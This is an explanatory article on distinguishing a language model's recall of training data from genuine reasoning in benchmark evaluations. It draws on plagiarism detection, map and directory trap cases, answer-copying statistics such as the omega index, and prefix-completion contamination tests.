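# Telling recall from reasoning in AI evaluations by the methods of plagiarism detection

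## What is the difference between recalling an answer and working it out?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers and outside researchers test what these programs can do, and many of these tests use questions that are already public. A model may therefore answer a question correctly by working it out or by recalling the answer from the text it learned from, and the score is the same either way. Some attempts to tell these apart resemble older methods for catching plagiarism and exam cheating, in which investigators look for similarities that coincidence cannot easily explain.

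In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published an example in the system card, or technical report, that accompanied its new model Claude Opus 4.5. The example used a problem from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Contestants had to find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 is nonempty and has 2025 as its least common multiple, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and submit m + n.

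AoPS Wiki's *2025 AIME II Problems/Problem 7* publishes three worked solutions. One counts the subsets that fail. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset fails if it contains no multiple of 3⁴ (2¹² subsets) or no multiple of 5² (2¹⁰ subsets), and 2⁸ subsets contain neither. That leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 good subsets. The fraction 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, so the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

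Claude's written working followed the same steps up to 27,904. Claude then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the count had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but Claude wrote 237.

Anthropic thinks the model had probably memorized the answer. It found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers in the training data despite targeted efforts to remove them, though it did not report finding this particular problem. The other explanation is that the model did the correct sum without writing it down. This is plausible because the right count was one line above the mistake and the fraction only needed reducing. Memorization still seems the better explanation, because nothing in the transcript leads from 60,671 to 237, but the transcript alone is not enough to be certain.

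### The basic terms

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next in the training data becomes more probable. These numbers can store some passages well enough for the finished model to reproduce them without looking anything up in the data. The training cutoff is the date at which the data ends. For the web pages used to train Claude Opus 4.5, it was May 2025, about three months after the contest.

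Questions written after a model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data, so comparing its scores on questions from before and after the cutoff helps distinguish recall from reasoning. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case. OpenAI had reported record results for GPT-4 on programming-contest problems from Codeforces, but it later emerged that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

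A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric for scoring them. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues say that the task and metric together stand in for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the reference answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that nobody can measure that phenomenon directly, as one can measure a person's height. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which checks the answer but not how it was reached. Where researchers disagree about a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what the phenomenon excludes, for example that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning".

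Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps give an examiner more evidence than the final answer alone. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to grade them. They accept that the steps may be unfaithful, meaning that they do not reflect the computation that produced the answer, so they propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes too.

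A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers choose safeguards by comparing the results with thresholds they set in advance. In one Anthropic trial, experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 for biology tasks scored higher than with earlier models but still made errors that left their protocols unworkable. A recalled answer is not obviously less important than a reasoned one in such a test, because the stored knowledge may itself be the hazard.

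### From recitation to derivation

A model recalls an answer when it produces it mainly by retrieving it, or a near copy of it, from what it stored in training. It reasons when it reaches the answer by steps that would still work if the details of the problem changed. If the contest problem used 1125 (3² × 5³) instead of 2025, the same counting method would give 53/64, and the answer would be 117. A model that had learned the method would still solve the problem, but one that had stored only the original answer, 237, would fail.

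Answers can range from pure recall to pure reasoning, with verbatim recitation at the recall end. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied that end in some detail in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and examined every passage that a model could continue for 32 tokens without error when given the first 32. They sorted these passages into three kinds, recitation, reconstruction and recollection, named after everyday words for human memory.

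- A model *recites* a passage that occurs many times in its training data, such as a Bible verse or a software licence. The threshold is six duplicates.
- It *reconstructs* a passage that follows an obvious pattern, such as a phrase that repeats or a list that counts upwards.
- It *recollects* whatever remains, that is, passages that are neither common nor patterned in these ways.

Recitation accounted for most of the memorized passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of the total in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Reconstruction makes copying hard to detect, because a model can perfectly reproduce a text that follows a pattern without having seen it, just as anyone who reads "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3" can supply the next item.

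Researchers disagree about how much apparent memory is really pattern-following. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, examined the same Pythia passages using the models' attention weights, the values that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. They trained separate small networks to classify passages by these weights, reasoning that if the three kinds of memory were different processes, the networks should be able to separate them. On the worst-separated category the networks reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications, of only 64.7%. The score rose to 89.0% with a simpler scheme that distinguishes passages the model *guesses* because the opening largely determines the rest, passages it *recalls*, and passages it does not reproduce. On this account recollection is not a separate process, and a significant share of the perfectly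 reproduced passages are guesses. The disagreement is about mechanism, in models that are small by current standards. On either view, a perfect copy of a predictable text is weak evidence that the model was trained on it.

These studies deal with passages of text. When a model answers questions, there is also a middle case, in which it remembers a method and applies it to new numbers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in two models from Cohere. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, the researchers estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's response. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical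 question almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the 5 million. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, and a document that influenced the response to one question about slopes usually influenced the others too. The researchers deliberately chose easy tasks that the models could do reliably, such as two-step arithmetic, so their result does not necessarily apply to a hard contest problem with its solution posted online.

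Fresh derivation, where the solver has no ready method and must find the steps, is at the far end. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for this, defining it as a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. If a model has seen 10,000 grade-school problems and solves the next one out of habit, they call that "comprehension". Under the broader definition given above, the same model does reason, provided its habit still works when the numbers change. The broader definition is easier to apply, since an examiner can change the numbers but can seldom find out how many similar problems a model has practised on. It also counts more cases as reasoning, because it does not distinguish a model that reached the answer 117 by devising the counting method on the spot from one that had seen the method a thousand times.

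### Exposure, reproducibility and use

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants of them in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers use the word inconsistently, and people arguing about contamination often confuse three separate claims. *Exposure* means that the item was in the model's training data. *Reproducibility* means that the model can produce the item, or something very close, when prompted. *Use* means that the model drew on the stored item when it answered the test question. Use requires exposure, but otherwise each can occur without the others.

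Exposure is the simplest to establish for anyone who has the training data, but few outsiders do. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had released either the data or adequate figures on its overlap with public tests. Test items get into training data without any intent to cheat. Web crawlers pick up the sites that host a test, many tests reuse material that was already online, and developers may store the questions that evaluators send to their models. A model exposed to a test item may still be unable to reproduce it. Dentan and colleagues cite an estimate that language models memorize up to 1% of their training data.

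A model can also reproduce text it was never exposed to, though this is rarer. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected the 50-token passages whose second half it could write exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near copies or shorter fragments remaining in the data, and others were predictable. When Liu and colleagues also deleted approximate matches, the figure fell to about 1%. So most of the 40% had been exposed in a looser sense, which is usually the sense that matters for a test question, because a rephrased solution gives away as much as the original. Predictability is the more serious problem. *Train Once,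 Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on the small open model OLMo-2-1B, reports that licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages the model could complete.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished questions. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newly released test, neither model reproduced the missing part of any problem.

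That contrast demonstrates reproducibility and is strong evidence of exposure, but it is weaker evidence of use. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a related Qwen model restores a question from its opening words (for how many integers n greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?) and then solves it correctly, step by step. The model needed memory to restore the question, but with the whole question available, it may well have been able to work out the answer, 7, which is the number of divisors of 24 other than 1.

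Controlled experiments confirm that a model's ability to reproduce stored answers can differ from its ability to use them. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, planted test sentences with their correct sentiment labels in the training data of BERT, a small early language model, and held back a comparable set. They then measured how much better the model did on the planted sentences than on the held-back ones, both at filling in the missing label and at the actual task after further training. In one setting the advantage was 15% for filling in labels but under 1% on the task, so the model had stored answers that barely helped it. When the planted sentences came early in training, the advantage on the task rose as high as 17% and exceeded the advantage in filling in labels. Evidently, a model can also benefit from answers that it does not give when asked directly.

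In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that three small open models scored 47.2% lower, on average, on multiple-choice questions whose answer options they could reproduce than on the rest. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of rote learning. The result is only a correlation, since the two groups of questions may differ in other ways, and a model that can reproduce a list of options can't necessarily pick the right one. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a model scores well on whatever it can recite.

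Similarity is direct evidence about whether a model has seen an answer and can reproduce it. Determining whether the model used that answer when responding requires a further argument, such as a comparison with similar questions that the model cannot have seen.

### Inferring a common source

Forensic similarity inference means concluding that two things have a common source because they resemble each other in a way that is very unlikely to have arisen independently. A teacher who finds the same peculiar sentence in two essays reasons this way. The intuition for language models, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a long passage could continue in so many ways that a model is very unlikely to produce the exact wording by chance.

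Inferring copying from a match depends on ruling out independent origins. Two solvers may both write 237 because it is the right answer, and two documents may have the same numbered headings because they follow the same convention. Investigators express the strength of the remaining evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if copying took place than if it did not.

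A test of this kind can give a false positive, flagging an item the model was never trained on, or a false negative, clearing an item it was trained on. Liu and colleagues started from passages that a model had already completed, rather than from a fair sample of unseen text, so their 40% is not a false-positive rate. The figures of Wu and colleagues come closer to one. When they showed the models 80% of each LiveMathBench problem instead of 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama each completed 5% of the problems exactly, presumably because so little remained to guess. Showing only 60% removed those apparent false positives, but it also lowered Qwen's completions on MATH-500 from 65.8% to 54.6%, and some of the lost completions were probably memorized. Anthropic ran into false negatives with the AIME. One of its filters dropped any training document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token sequences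 with a test, but the rephrased questions got through.

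## How do investigators infer copying from similarity?

Investigators can most easily rule out an independent origin when the matching item is false and nobody else had a reason to invent it. Publishers of directories and maps therefore plant such items. Rural Telephone Service, a company in Kansas, put fictitious entries in its telephone directory. Feist Publications took listings from Rural without permission for a directory of a larger area, and 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in its 1983 edition were identical to Rural's. Nearly all of these matches are weak evidence on their own, since two honest compilers will print the same name and number for the same subscriber. But four of them were entries Rural had invented, which Feist could not have found through independent research.

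The traps were good evidence that Feist had copied, but in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an earlier judgment for Rural. It held that copyright protects originality, not the labour of collecting facts.

Rockford Map Publishers hid its name in maps showing who owns each parcel of land by giving some owners false middle initials that spelled "Rockford Map Inc." from top to bottom. It planted 14 of these initials in each of four townships, and 54 of the 56 reappeared in a rival's maps. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *Rockford Map Publishers, Inc. v. Directory Service Co. of Colorado, Inc* (1985), the rival had hired a local resident to check the county's land records but gave her enlargements of Rockford's maps as a worksheet. She spent about 75 hours checking, and nearly all the false initials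 remained, so traps can expose copying even by someone who also did substantial work of their own.

Traps are a poor measure of how much someone copied. In *RL Polk & Co. v. Musser* (1952), the court found 14 invented people and streets in a city directory and inferred that the publisher's staff had copied them from a competitor. But the publisher had sent 18 people from house to house, and they had collected all but about 450 of the directory's roughly 47,000 names. Even on a generous estimate, copied names made up less than half of 1% of the book. By contrast, the 1993 atlas of the Philadelphia region in *Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Andrew H. Amsterdam* (1997) contained only four of the plaintiff's traps, but the court found that more than a fifth of its information came from the plaintiff's atlases. The employee who did most of the drafting believed that he had to confirm each item elsewhere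 before copying it, which presumably excluded most of the streets that did not exist.

### Errors and rare words that nobody planted

Accidental errors can also be evidence of copying. Gawthrop noted that if a mapmaker draws a street at a slightly wrong angle and a rival's map has exactly the same error, the rival probably traced the first map.

Editors of ancient texts have used shared mistakes as evidence of copying since at least the nineteenth century, when the approach became known as the method of Karl Lachmann, a German philologist. Many such texts survive only in handwritten copies of earlier copies, and editors try to work out which copies descend from which. A correct reading shared by two manuscripts may simply be what the author wrote, but if both contain the same odd mistake, they probably descend from a copy that had it. Editors discount mistakes that scribes tend to make independently.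 For example, when two nearby lines end in the same word, a scribe may skip from one to the other and leave out the text in between.

Forensic linguists infer copying from rare shared words rather than shared errors. Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, describes three student essays with suspicious similarities. Their first 500 words shared 72 different vocabulary items, while three independent essays from the same batch shared only 13, mostly words central to the topic. Coulthard considers shared words that each text uses exactly once to be the best evidence. The topic is unlikely to explain them, because a word central to it would have come up again.

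Ordinary words can also form a rare combination. Coulthard examined a disputed police interview in which the sentence "I asked her if I could carry her bags" matched one in the suspect's statement. A Google search for "I asked her if I could" gave 7,770 results. Adding "carry" reduced them to seven, and searching for the full sentence gave none.

Coulthard thinks a single short string can be conclusive. He knew of no mistaken accusation in a plagiarism case, but he acknowledged that the error rate was the hardest thing to supply and challenged other academics to measure it. In *The idea of progress in forensic authorship analysis*, Grant (2022) lists the need for such validation studies among the major changes in forensic science.

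Similarity alone does not show who copied from whom. Manuscript editors look for errors that no scribe could have corrected by guesswork. If one copy contains such an error and another does not, the second cannot have been copied from the first. Coulthard found similar evidence of direction in a 1978 murder case, in which police produced a confession and a record of an interview that supposedly came before it. In the record, the suspect says that the men were shouting, and the officer replies, "Who said what?" The question fits badly after "shouting" but leads neatly into the next sentence of the confession, "I heard Jimmy say...". This suggests that someone wrote the questions to fit existing answers.

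### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts all these inferences into one formula:

likelihood ratio = P(match given copying) / P(match given independence)

A ratio of 1 favours neither explanation. In the contest problem about the divisors of 2025, suppose that one contestant could see another's paper and that both submitted the same answer. If a copier always copies exactly, the numerator is 1. If 60% of contestants solve the problem and both submitted the correct answer, 237, the ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is very weak evidence of copying.

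Now suppose that both submitted 59. A contestant can reach this answer by subtracting the two kinds of failing subset and forgetting to add back the 256 that belong to both. That leaves 27,648/32,768, or 27/32, and 27 + 32 = 59. If 5% of contestants make this slip, the ratio is 20. Suppose instead that both submitted 411. No obvious slip leads to this answer, and if only one contestant in 1,000 would write it independently, the ratio is 1,000. A shared mistake is therefore strong evidence of copying only to the extent that contestants are unlikely to make it independently.

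If matches are independent, their ratios multiply. Two shared mistakes as arbitrary as 411 give a ratio of a million. Shared correct answers also raise the combined ratio, but more slowly. Ten of them at about 1.7 each give a ratio of about 165.

The numerator is often well below 1, because copiers do not always reproduce a telltale detail. The Philadelphia atlas reproduced about 2% of the plaintiff's roughly 200 trap streets. If such a copier has a 2% chance of reproducing any given trap, the absence of that trap has a ratio of 0.98, which is very weak evidence against copying.

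The probability that two works would match without copying can change over time. In the 1920s the founder of the map company General Drafting and his assistant invented a hamlet called Agloe, in New York State, to catch copyists. A nearby fishing lodge later took the name, so an honest surveyor could have come across a real Agloe.

An investigator calculates the odds that someone copied by multiplying the ratio by the odds before the match was found. If those were 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 raises them only to 1 to 10, and the suspect is still probably innocent. The ratio also compares only the two explanations used to calculate it. In the Lebanon directory case, for example, the defendants suggested that the plaintiff could have smuggled the false names into their book with the help of one of their own canvassers. Kirkpatrick treated these traps as enough to require an answer from the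 defendants, but not enough to settle the case.

### Answer-copying statistics

In a multiple-choice examination, every pair of examinees will share some answers, so the investigator has to decide how much agreement is suspicious. One solution is to ignore shared correct answers, which are the weakest evidence of copying. The Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organization, uses the K-index, which Lewis and Thayer (1998) describe in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* as a measure of unusual agreement between two people's incorrect responses. This method can't detect copying from a perfect paper, because the two examinees share no incorrect answers. For the same reason, it can't detect that a model has memorized a correct answer key.

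The omega (ω) index, which James Wollack introduced in 1997, counts all matches and allows for how predictable each one was. New measures such as the one in *Weighted Answer Similarity Analysis* (2025) still take it as their starting point. It is defined as:

ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation of the matches

For each question i, the investigator takes the suspected source's answer and estimates πᵢ, the probability that the suspected copier would have chosen it without copying. The expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities, and the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

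These probabilities depend on the suspected copier's ability, usually written θ. Each option v of question i has an intercept ξᵢᵥ for its general popularity and a slope λᵢᵥ for how that popularity changes with ability. The probability that a person of ability θ chooses the option is exp(ξᵢᵥ + λᵢᵥθ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the question's options. A strong student will probably match the source's correct answers and is less likely to match the mistakes. Thirty matches would therefore be suspicious between two weak students but may be unremarkable between two excellent ones.

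Suppose an examination has 40 questions and the match probability is 0.5 for each. The expected number of matches is 20, and the variance is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.16. If the two examinees agree on 32 questions, ω is (32 − 20)/3.16, or about 3.8. Under the normal approximation that investigators often use, two independent examinees would match on at least 32 questions about once in 13,500 comparisons.

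Counting matches has a theoretical justification. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) shows that the likelihood ratio for a given number of matches rises with that number, whichever answers the copier took. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging every pair above some threshold therefore catches the most copying for a given false-positive rate. The proof assumes that the investigator knows the true match probabilities and looks only at the total, which omits how improbable each match was. A match with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.9 to the numerator of ω and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.999, although their likelihood ratios are 10 and 1,000 respectively. The index is designed for many moderately improbable matches, and a single extremely improbable match adds little more to the numerator than one of those.

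To measure false accusations, Romero and colleagues used school examinations in Colombia. For each of 12 examinations, they drew 100,000 pairs of children who had sat it in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. They set the threshold to flag one innocent pair in 1,000. Their preferred version of ω flagged between 0.52 and 1.07 per 1,000, while the worst version of a rival index flagged up to 2.59. To see how much copying each index would catch, they then forced some answers to agree, and ω caught the most. In a test of a language model, the equivalent of an innocent pair is a matched control, an item that the model cannot have seen but that resembles the suspected one in source, style and length.

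### The problem of many comparisons

A chance of one in 13,500 is much stronger evidence of copying if an invigilator saw one student looking at another's paper and the investigator checked only that pair than if a computer found the pair by comparing everyone with everyone else. Among 1,000 examinees there are 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs. If nobody copied and every pair had the match probabilities in the example, about 37 pairs would still reach an ω of 3.8. The exact binomial calculation gives about 45, because the normal approximation slightly understates the chance of extreme results.

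The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. The Educational Testing Service has based its threshold for the K-index on this principle since 1996, and Wesolowsky, who designed a method for screening large classes, uses it to prevent false accusations from what he calls "data dredging". To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 5% in the example, the test for each pair must have a false-positive rate of one in ten million, which requires at least 36 matches out of 40. This stricter threshold also makes copying much harder to detect. A student who copied 20 answers and worked out the rest would reach 32 matches about 25% of the time but 36 matches only 0.6% of the time.

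A less severe approach limits the expected share of accusations that are false, instead of trying to avoid every false accusation. Romero and colleagues recommend it for finding examination rooms where cheating was widespread. The Colombian authorities make a whole room retake the examination, under stricter supervision, if such an index flags more than 60% of the students. They do not use the index to convict individuals.

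Investigators can easily overlook how many comparisons they are making. According to *Defining error rates and power for detecting answer copying* (2001), testing pairs one at a time falsely flagged almost three times as many examinees as the nominal rate implied. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) give an example from crime laboratories in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*. To decide whether a tool cut a certain wire, an examiner slides the wire along a test cut until the scratches line up. Each position is another chance for a coincidental match, even though the process feels like one comparison. A wire 2 mm thick and a two-sided cut 15 mm long require at least 15 separate comparisons. If the chance of a false match is e each time, the chance of at least one in n independent comparisons is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With the 2% rate that Vanderplas and colleagues derived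 from studies of similar marks, the chance is 26% for 15 comparisons.

Tests for contamination can go wrong in the same way. An investigator who checks 500 questions on each of 20 models makes 10,000 comparisons, and a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false flags. The number grows again if the investigator tries several prompts and reports only the most striking completion. (The actual false-positive rates are a separate matter, which depends on measurements with unseen items.)

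### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The calculation of ω assumes that, once ability is taken into account, a match on one question does not make a match on another more likely. A shared misconception violates this assumption because it can produce the same wrong answer to several questions. Suppose the 40 questions in the example form 20 pairs, and two examinees always match on both questions in a pair or on neither. The expected number of matches is still 20, but the standard deviation rises to 4.47 and ω falls to 2.7. By the same approximation as before, the number of innocent pairs among the 1,000 examinees that reach 32 matches would rise from 37 to about 1,800.

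Language models probably violate this assumption more than students do. They learn from much of the same text, and even models from different companies make correlated errors. Some of that text is model-generated, like some of the contest answers in Anthropic's training data, so one model can learn another's mistakes.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio also requires a known comparison population, people or models that did not copy, to show how common a match is without copying. Kalender's (2012) program *catcher* computes ω from the examinees' responses, estimates of their ability and the parameters of each question. An examination authority can estimate the abilities and parameters from a large number of exam papers. In Colombia, for example, about 60,000 children took a single mathematics examination. There are far fewer language models, many are closely related, and most developers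 publish too little about their training data for an outsider to know which models did not copy. Counts from the web can't replace the comparison population, because they show how often people have written a phrase, and a model may be more likely than a person to choose it.

The choice of population matters even where the statistics are highly developed. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* describes a way to search DNA databases in which the likelihood ratio needed to declare a match rises with the number of comparisons. In simulated searches of a database of 50,000 people, the number of false matches agreed with the prediction. The paper attributes this to the simulated crime stains and the database coming from the same population, as the method assumes. Nobody can yet confirm that a similar assumption holds for a set of commercial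 language models.

The last assumption is that the two parties did not share a teacher or textbook. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that students with similar schooling may give similar answers without copying. Their error rates probably understate this problem, because a room generally held pupils from one school. Most pairs from different rooms would therefore have had different teachers, and classmates who did not copy may well match more often than those pairs.

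Language models learn from much of the same web text, so if two models give the same strange answer, both may have learned it from the same page. The match is therefore poor evidence that one learned from the other. When the question is whether a model has seen a particular test item, however, it matters whether the shared source copied from the test or predates it. Suppose a model's solution uses the same peculiar variable name as the official one. If the model picked up the name from a forum post that quoted the official solution, it was exposed to that solution, even if it never saw the original file. If the test's author took the name from an old textbook that the model also learned from, the model may never have seen the test. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find a detail that originated with the test and check that it does not appear in anything older.

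## Can distinctive wording or code show that a model has seen the answer?

An exact match in wording is strong evidence that a model has seen a text if a model that had not seen it would be very unlikely to write the same words. Investigators who suspect a person of copying can only estimate that chance, for example by counting search results. With a language model they can calculate part of it, because the model gives a probability to every token that could come next.

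### The probability of a continuation

A model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and on the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities. For a continuation of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × ... × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, ..., yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities falls quickly as the text gets longer. In an example from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), each token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, but the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. Even that is unusually high for an exact passage of this length.

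Suppose two mathematics problems end with sentences of eight tokens each, counting every word and punctuation mark as one token. The first ends "Express your answer as a common fraction." and the second "How many purple kites does Odalys repaint?" A model that has seen neither problem might assign "Express" a probability of 0.3 and each of the other seven tokens 0.95, because the sentence is a stock phrase. The sentence then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95⁷, or about 0.21. The question about kites could have continued in many other ways after almost every token. If each of its tokens has a probability of 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

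Suppose a model that has memorized either problem gives the exact completion 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.21, or about 4, for the stock phrase and 90 million for the kites. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, counted 6,519 occurrences of the stock phrase in the training data of the open model OLMo 2.

An investigator can measure how probable the suspected model finds a text, but the difficulty in practice is finding a baseline for comparison, because the probability may be high either from memory or because the text is easy to predict. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because it is a common placeholder name. They therefore divide the probability of an ending after its own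 opening by its average probability after 5,000 randomly chosen openings. A passage ending in "Saginaw Bay" scored 2.9, while one ending in "Autonomie Club" scored 3,358. In the largest models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier criteria would have counted as memorized had common endings.

This ratio cannot identify endings that are generally rare but easy to predict from the text before them. For example, if a problem defines m and n, a model can guess that it will end by asking for m + n. Matched controls account for both kinds of predictability. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 newer ones. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of passages it could not have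 seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recall may have been prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and almost zero, which makes long matches much better evidence of recall than short ones, though they are rarer.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorize far more text than it is likely to output. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. The model gave no 50-token passage of the later book's own prose a probability above about 10⁻²¹. Passages above that threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the model would be expected to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. An investigator who sees only the model's output, as outsiders usually do, would miss most of what it had memorized.

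### Prefix-completion tests

A prefix-completion test gives the model the start of a test item and checks whether it reproduces the rest, so the investigator needs only the model's output. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) used an early version with two prompts. The "guided instruction" named the dataset and asked the model to finish an item exactly as it appeared there. This was compared with a "general instruction", which asked for a suitable ending without naming the dataset.

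One item from WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and then adds, "It waited at the top." With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote the missing sentence exactly: "The cat waited at the top." With the general instruction, it paraphrased the sentence and mentioned the chase again. The difference suggests that the dataset's name prompted GPT-4 to recall something from training, but the match is weak evidence that it had seen this item. The correct ending only replaces "It" with "The cat", so a model that knew the dataset's usual format could have worked it out.

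Golchin and Surdeanu tested ten items from each part of a dataset and counted the part as contaminated if the model completed one item exactly or two almost exactly. When GPT-4 judged the completions, its verdicts matched those of human experts in 27 of 28 cases. But the experts applied the same rule to the completions, so their agreement does not confirm that the items were in the training data. In a better check, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets for which it had shown no sign of contamination. It then reproduced at least one item exactly from each.

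Wu and colleagues dispensed with instructions and tested whole benchmarks. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text, without the formatting of a chat.
3. Let the model continue, always choosing the most probable next token.
4. Count how often the continuation matches the missing text exactly, and how often it contains the correct answer.
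5. Compare the results with those of another model and with newer problems.

The table gives the share of problems that two models completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |

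Llama's 3.8% on MATH-500 is a rough estimate of how many endings a model can predict, although Qwen is better at math and might predict somewhat more. The two AIME contests are a closer comparison, because they have the same style and length and took place a year apart. Qwen completed six problems from the 2024 contest and none from the 2025 contest, which was held after the model's release. These numbers are small, but results on the much larger MATH-500 also suggest that Qwen had seen the problems. Given only 40% of each problem, Qwen completed 39.2% of them exactly and Llama completed 0.6%. Anand found no false positives among exact matches on recent AIME problems when models were given 40% or 60% of each.

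A low completion rate is much harder to interpret. MinervaMath is older than both models and Qwen completed almost none of it, perhaps because Qwen had not memorized it, but also because the missing parts are about twice as long as in MATH-500. Further training can also hide memorization. Given the first 60% of each problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500, but the version trained further as an assistant completed only 7.4%, even though that training could not have undone the base model's exposure.

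The format of the prompt also affects the results. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6% correctly in plain text but 20.2% in the chat format. Many commercial models are available only as assistants and tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) found that 92.9% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies were in the voice of an assistant when the prompt gave no further context, and therefore did not treat the model's results as evidence about contamination.

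### Questioning a model about code

Investigators can instead ask an assistant what it remembers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) applied this approach to 500 programming tasks based on real problems in 12 public Python projects. In the normal test, a model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The original programmers' fix, called the gold patch, is the reference solution. OpenAI became suspicious partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible.

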